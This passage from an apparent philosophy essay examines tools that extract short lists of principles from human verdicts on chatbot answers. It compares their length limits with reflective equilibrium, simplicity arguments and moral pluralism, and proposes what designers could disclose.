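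The scoring rule has the greatest effect on rare duties. Suppose one principle is relevant to 90 of 100 verdicts and gets 50 right and 40 wrong, for a score of 10. Another is relevant to only nine and gets all of them right, for a score of 9. The second principle ranks lower, and the 10% threshold would remove it anyway. In the example with four principles, this threshold would remove the last one even without a length limit.

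An automated extractor might give too little weight to a duty not to kill, because few everyday choices involve killing. Bell and colleagues argue that chatbot principles about safety and harm will likewise receive too little emphasis, because ordinary conversations seldom call for them. They therefore add principles drawn from a survey in which people described, in general terms, how AI should behave. Participants in their study preferred the resulting list to one produced by Findeis and colleagues' method. Ross would have approved of collecting general convictions separately, because he was surest of the general duties.

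### What the list leaves to the language model

An extracted list, like Ross's, gives no weights, so a language model has to supply them. Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters by applying the same lists in two ways. In one, a language model read the principles and reached a verdict with no set rule for combining them, and in the other, each applicable principle counted as one vote. The two methods agreed on only 73% of verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

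Language models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both classed a principle as relevant to a pair of answers, their verdicts on which answer it favoured matched 72% of the time. A single model's verdicts matched about 80% of the time when it repeated the task. Much of what determines the verdicts is therefore missing from the list of principles, as with Hooker's appeal to conventional morality.

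### Whether language models prefer simple hypotheses

A neural network may favour simplicity even if nobody designs it to. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions that assign a yes or a no to each combination. Nearly all of them have no short description. If training selected at random among the functions that fit the examples, it would almost certainly produce one without any pattern, and the network would fail on new cases. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions, strongly enough to offset the far greater number of complicated ones.

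*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studies how transformers, the type of network inside most language models, infer a rule from examples in their input. In one task, the output depended on either all of the input numbers or only half of them. A rule that uses half the numbers is also a rule that uses all of them, with the others multiplied by zero. So when only half mattered, both hypotheses fitted the examples, and the transformers used the simpler one. Bayes' rule explains this without a prior in favour of simplicity, by the same reasoning about likelihoods that Huemer favours and Zhao applies to monism.

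Sun and Saparov (2025) are less encouraging about the hypotheses that language models state in words. For *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, they wrote a program that generates formal logic puzzles, each with many valid explanations, and checked whether the models' answers were correct and whether they were simple. The models coped with simple puzzles but struggled when a puzzle's imaginary world was complicated, and had trouble producing good hypotheses. Worked examples and extra training did not solve the problem.

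The extractors provide more direct evidence, and it does not suggest a strong preference for broad principles. Clifford and colleagues ran the original method with six language models. In one run, with DeepSeek v3.1 on 520 verdicts, half of the 30 selected principles each applied to about two pairs or fewer (0.4%). On average, the principles matched 88% of the training verdicts they applied to, but only 59% of the held-back ones. The model overfitted in the way Williamson describes, by proposing a separate rule for almost every case.

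The results on artificial tasks may not carry over to moral principles, for three reasons. In those tasks everyone can agree which hypothesis is simpler, because it uses fewer numbers or has a shorter description, but the simplicity of a moral theory depends partly on the vocabulary used to state it. The network's bias toward simplicity also applies to the function it computes, not the sentences it writes, so a language model could reach its verdicts in a complicated way and then sum them up in six words, as a person judging a footbridge case could. Finally, a language model may propose "be honest" mainly because people write it so often, and a common phrase need not be part of the simplest theory.

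### A model with an adjustable weight on simplicity

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) gave simplicity an explicit role when they turned reflective equilibrium into a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. The model scores each combination of a theory and a person's commitments, such as the verdicts they accept, on three counts. *Account* is how well the theory covers the current commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when a theory has few principles from which a lot follows. *Faithfulness* is how close the current commitments are to the ones the person started with. The overall score is a weighted sum:

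score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

The 100 verdicts can illustrate a simplified version of this model. Suppose the four-principle theory has a systematicity of 0.75 and accounts for all the verdicts, while the three-principle theory has a systematicity of 0.80 and accounts for 95% of them. A person could also adopt the three-principle theory and give up the five verdicts it doesn't account for, which would raise account to 1 but lower faithfulness to 0.95.

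| Theory and verdicts | a = 0.4, s = 0.2, f = 0.4 | a = 0.3, s = 0.5, f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four principles, all verdicts kept | 0.950 | 0.875 |
| Three principles, all verdicts kept | 0.940 | 0.885 |
| Three principles, five verdicts given up | 0.940 | 0.890 |

The model first chooses the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats. With the first set of weights, it chooses four principles and keeps every verdict. With the second, it chooses three principles and then gives up the five verdicts. The weight on systematicity produced this result, so a critic can ask why it should be 0.5 and not 0.2.

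An extractor's limit is also a number that a user can change. But the extractor only adjusts principles to fit verdicts, while the model also adjusts verdicts to fit principles. The extractor therefore counts the five verdicts only as a small loss of fit. In the model, giving them up is a separate step with its own penalty.

DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a summary on the website of Betz's research group, reports a proof that the process always reaches a point where nothing changes. That point may differ from person to person. In simulations for Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), the model increased agreement but did not yield unique results. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one set of views. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) summarises a wider project that uses simulations to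 study what the method can achieve.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects this work with language models by treating the formal models as descriptions of where a language model might end up if it kept revising its answers to make them cohere. It links greater coherence with greater accuracy in theory and in experiments. Defenders of reflective equilibrium would welcome this, but accuracy is easier to test on factual questions than on moral ones.

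### Who would accept the limit

People who think simplicity is evidence of truth have little reason to accept a limit on the number of principles. They may hold that each additional principle makes a theory less probable, but that doesn't make a theory with four principles impossible. Suppose a fourth principle halves a theory's prior probability, and each of the five verdicts has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the verdicts multiply the odds in favour of the four-principle theory by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, which far outweighs the halving. Zhao's argument for monism gives no more support to a limit, because it concerns what makes acts wrong, whereas Findeis and colleagues say their principles only correlate with the verdicts and may not be the reasons behind them.

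Hooker and Powers could not defend the three-principle list either, because they use simplicity only as a tie-breaker and that list fits worse than the four-principle one. Even when a short list and a longer one fit equally well, Findeis and colleagues' program may well return the longer one.

The reasoning of the extractors' designers is closest to the argument from overfitting. Findeis and colleagues describe a small n as a strong form of *regularisation*, which means restricting a model so that it does not fit errors in the data. The fall from 88% to 59% in Clifford and colleagues' test shows that some restriction is necessary. But Williamson's argument supports a penalty for extra principles that lets their number grow with the evidence, rather than a fixed limit.

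The restriction also gives little protection against errors that many people share. Findeis and colleagues found a principle that favoured "overly lengthy" answers. It was relevant to 97% of the Chatbot Arena verdicts they tested and matched 57% of those, so a rule that discards principles with few applications would keep it. On another set of human verdicts, three of the six extracted lists included an instruction to prefer wordy or redundant answers.

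These shared errors are at least easy to notice on a short list. Hardly anyone would endorse "Select the response that includes redundant information" after reading it, but the same preference could go unnoticed among the millions of numbers inside an ordinary model. If Kant's clause about the superiority of husbands had appeared on a list of five principles, a reader could have objected to it. Being easy to check is a reason to show people a short list, but it is not a reason to believe the principles on it.

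Pluralists would object most strongly to the limit on the number of principles, since it gives up fit with the verdicts to keep the list short. With a limit of five, an extractor could return Ross's shorter list of duties but not his original seven, whatever the verdicts were. Ross would want to know what the five verdicts were about before accepting any list that contradicted them.

A language model judging freely matched 64.5% of the new verdicts, against 60.7% for a vote among the principles, which particularists could take as evidence that good judgment goes beyond principles. But with Clifford and colleagues' revised principles, the gap shrank from 3.8 points to 0.9, so at least some of what the language model had been adding could be written down as principles. A particularist could reply that both methods still got about a third of the verdicts wrong.

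Those who regard simplicity as a practical convenience can accept a limit on the list's length fairly easily, and their view is closest to the reasons the designers give. Findeis and colleagues want lists that people can read and edit, and they recommend an ordinary model, which nobody can read, when accuracy matters most. If the list is only a summary, convenience is enough to justify their limit. But people can also use such lists to train language models or to judge new cases. The five verdicts would then be reversed because a longer list was less convenient, and Zhao argues that convenience is the wrong kind of reason for a moral verdict.

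### What designers could disclose

Designers could make the limit open to argument by reporting the fit at several limits. One principle fits 60% of the 100 verdicts, two fit 85%, three fit 95% and four fit 100%. Anyone who saw these figures would know that the limit of three was a choice and that a fourth principle would fit the remaining 5%. Varying the limit need not be expensive, because the program has already ranked the principles. Clifford and colleagues report that all the results in their study, which involved about 350,000 requests to language models, cost $250.

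A list of the verdicts that the principles get wrong would be even more useful than the percentage. The extractor already has this information, since it compares its verdicts with the original ones to calculate the fit. If the five verdicts had nothing in common, a reader might attribute them to error. If they all condemned killing one person to save others, they would be more like the counterexamples that Beckstead thinks can defeat a theory, and the reader could ask to restore the fourth principle. Designers could also list the principles that the 10% threshold removed, since a principle that is rarely relevant but always right is worth reconsidering.

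Designers should also run more than one language model, because lists that fit the verdicts about equally well can have very different content. Clifford and colleagues used two models to extract principles from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects. One list matched 65.7% of the held-out verdicts and the other 66.0%. The first stressed understanding people's concerns and relationships, while the second focused more on practical advice and inviting people to say more. A reader who saw only one list might think it was the only explanation of the verdicts. Findeis and colleagues publish the best, median and worst lists from their repeated runs, and their software displays a warning about interpretation whenever it produces a list.

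Asking people for their reasons could help to choose between such lists. Bell and colleagues describe a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In two possible answers, the chatbot politely says it doesn't understand, and the judge prefers the longer one. An extractor might infer that people want more detail, but the judge explained that the shorter answer seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English.

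People's explanations carry some information, though Schwitzgebel's work on philosophers suggests they are not always reliable. For 5,000 verdicts on pairs of answers, Movva and colleagues compared the features their program had found with the reasons people had written, which the program had not used. In 60% of cases, the stated reason matched at least one of the features found in that pair, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the rest.
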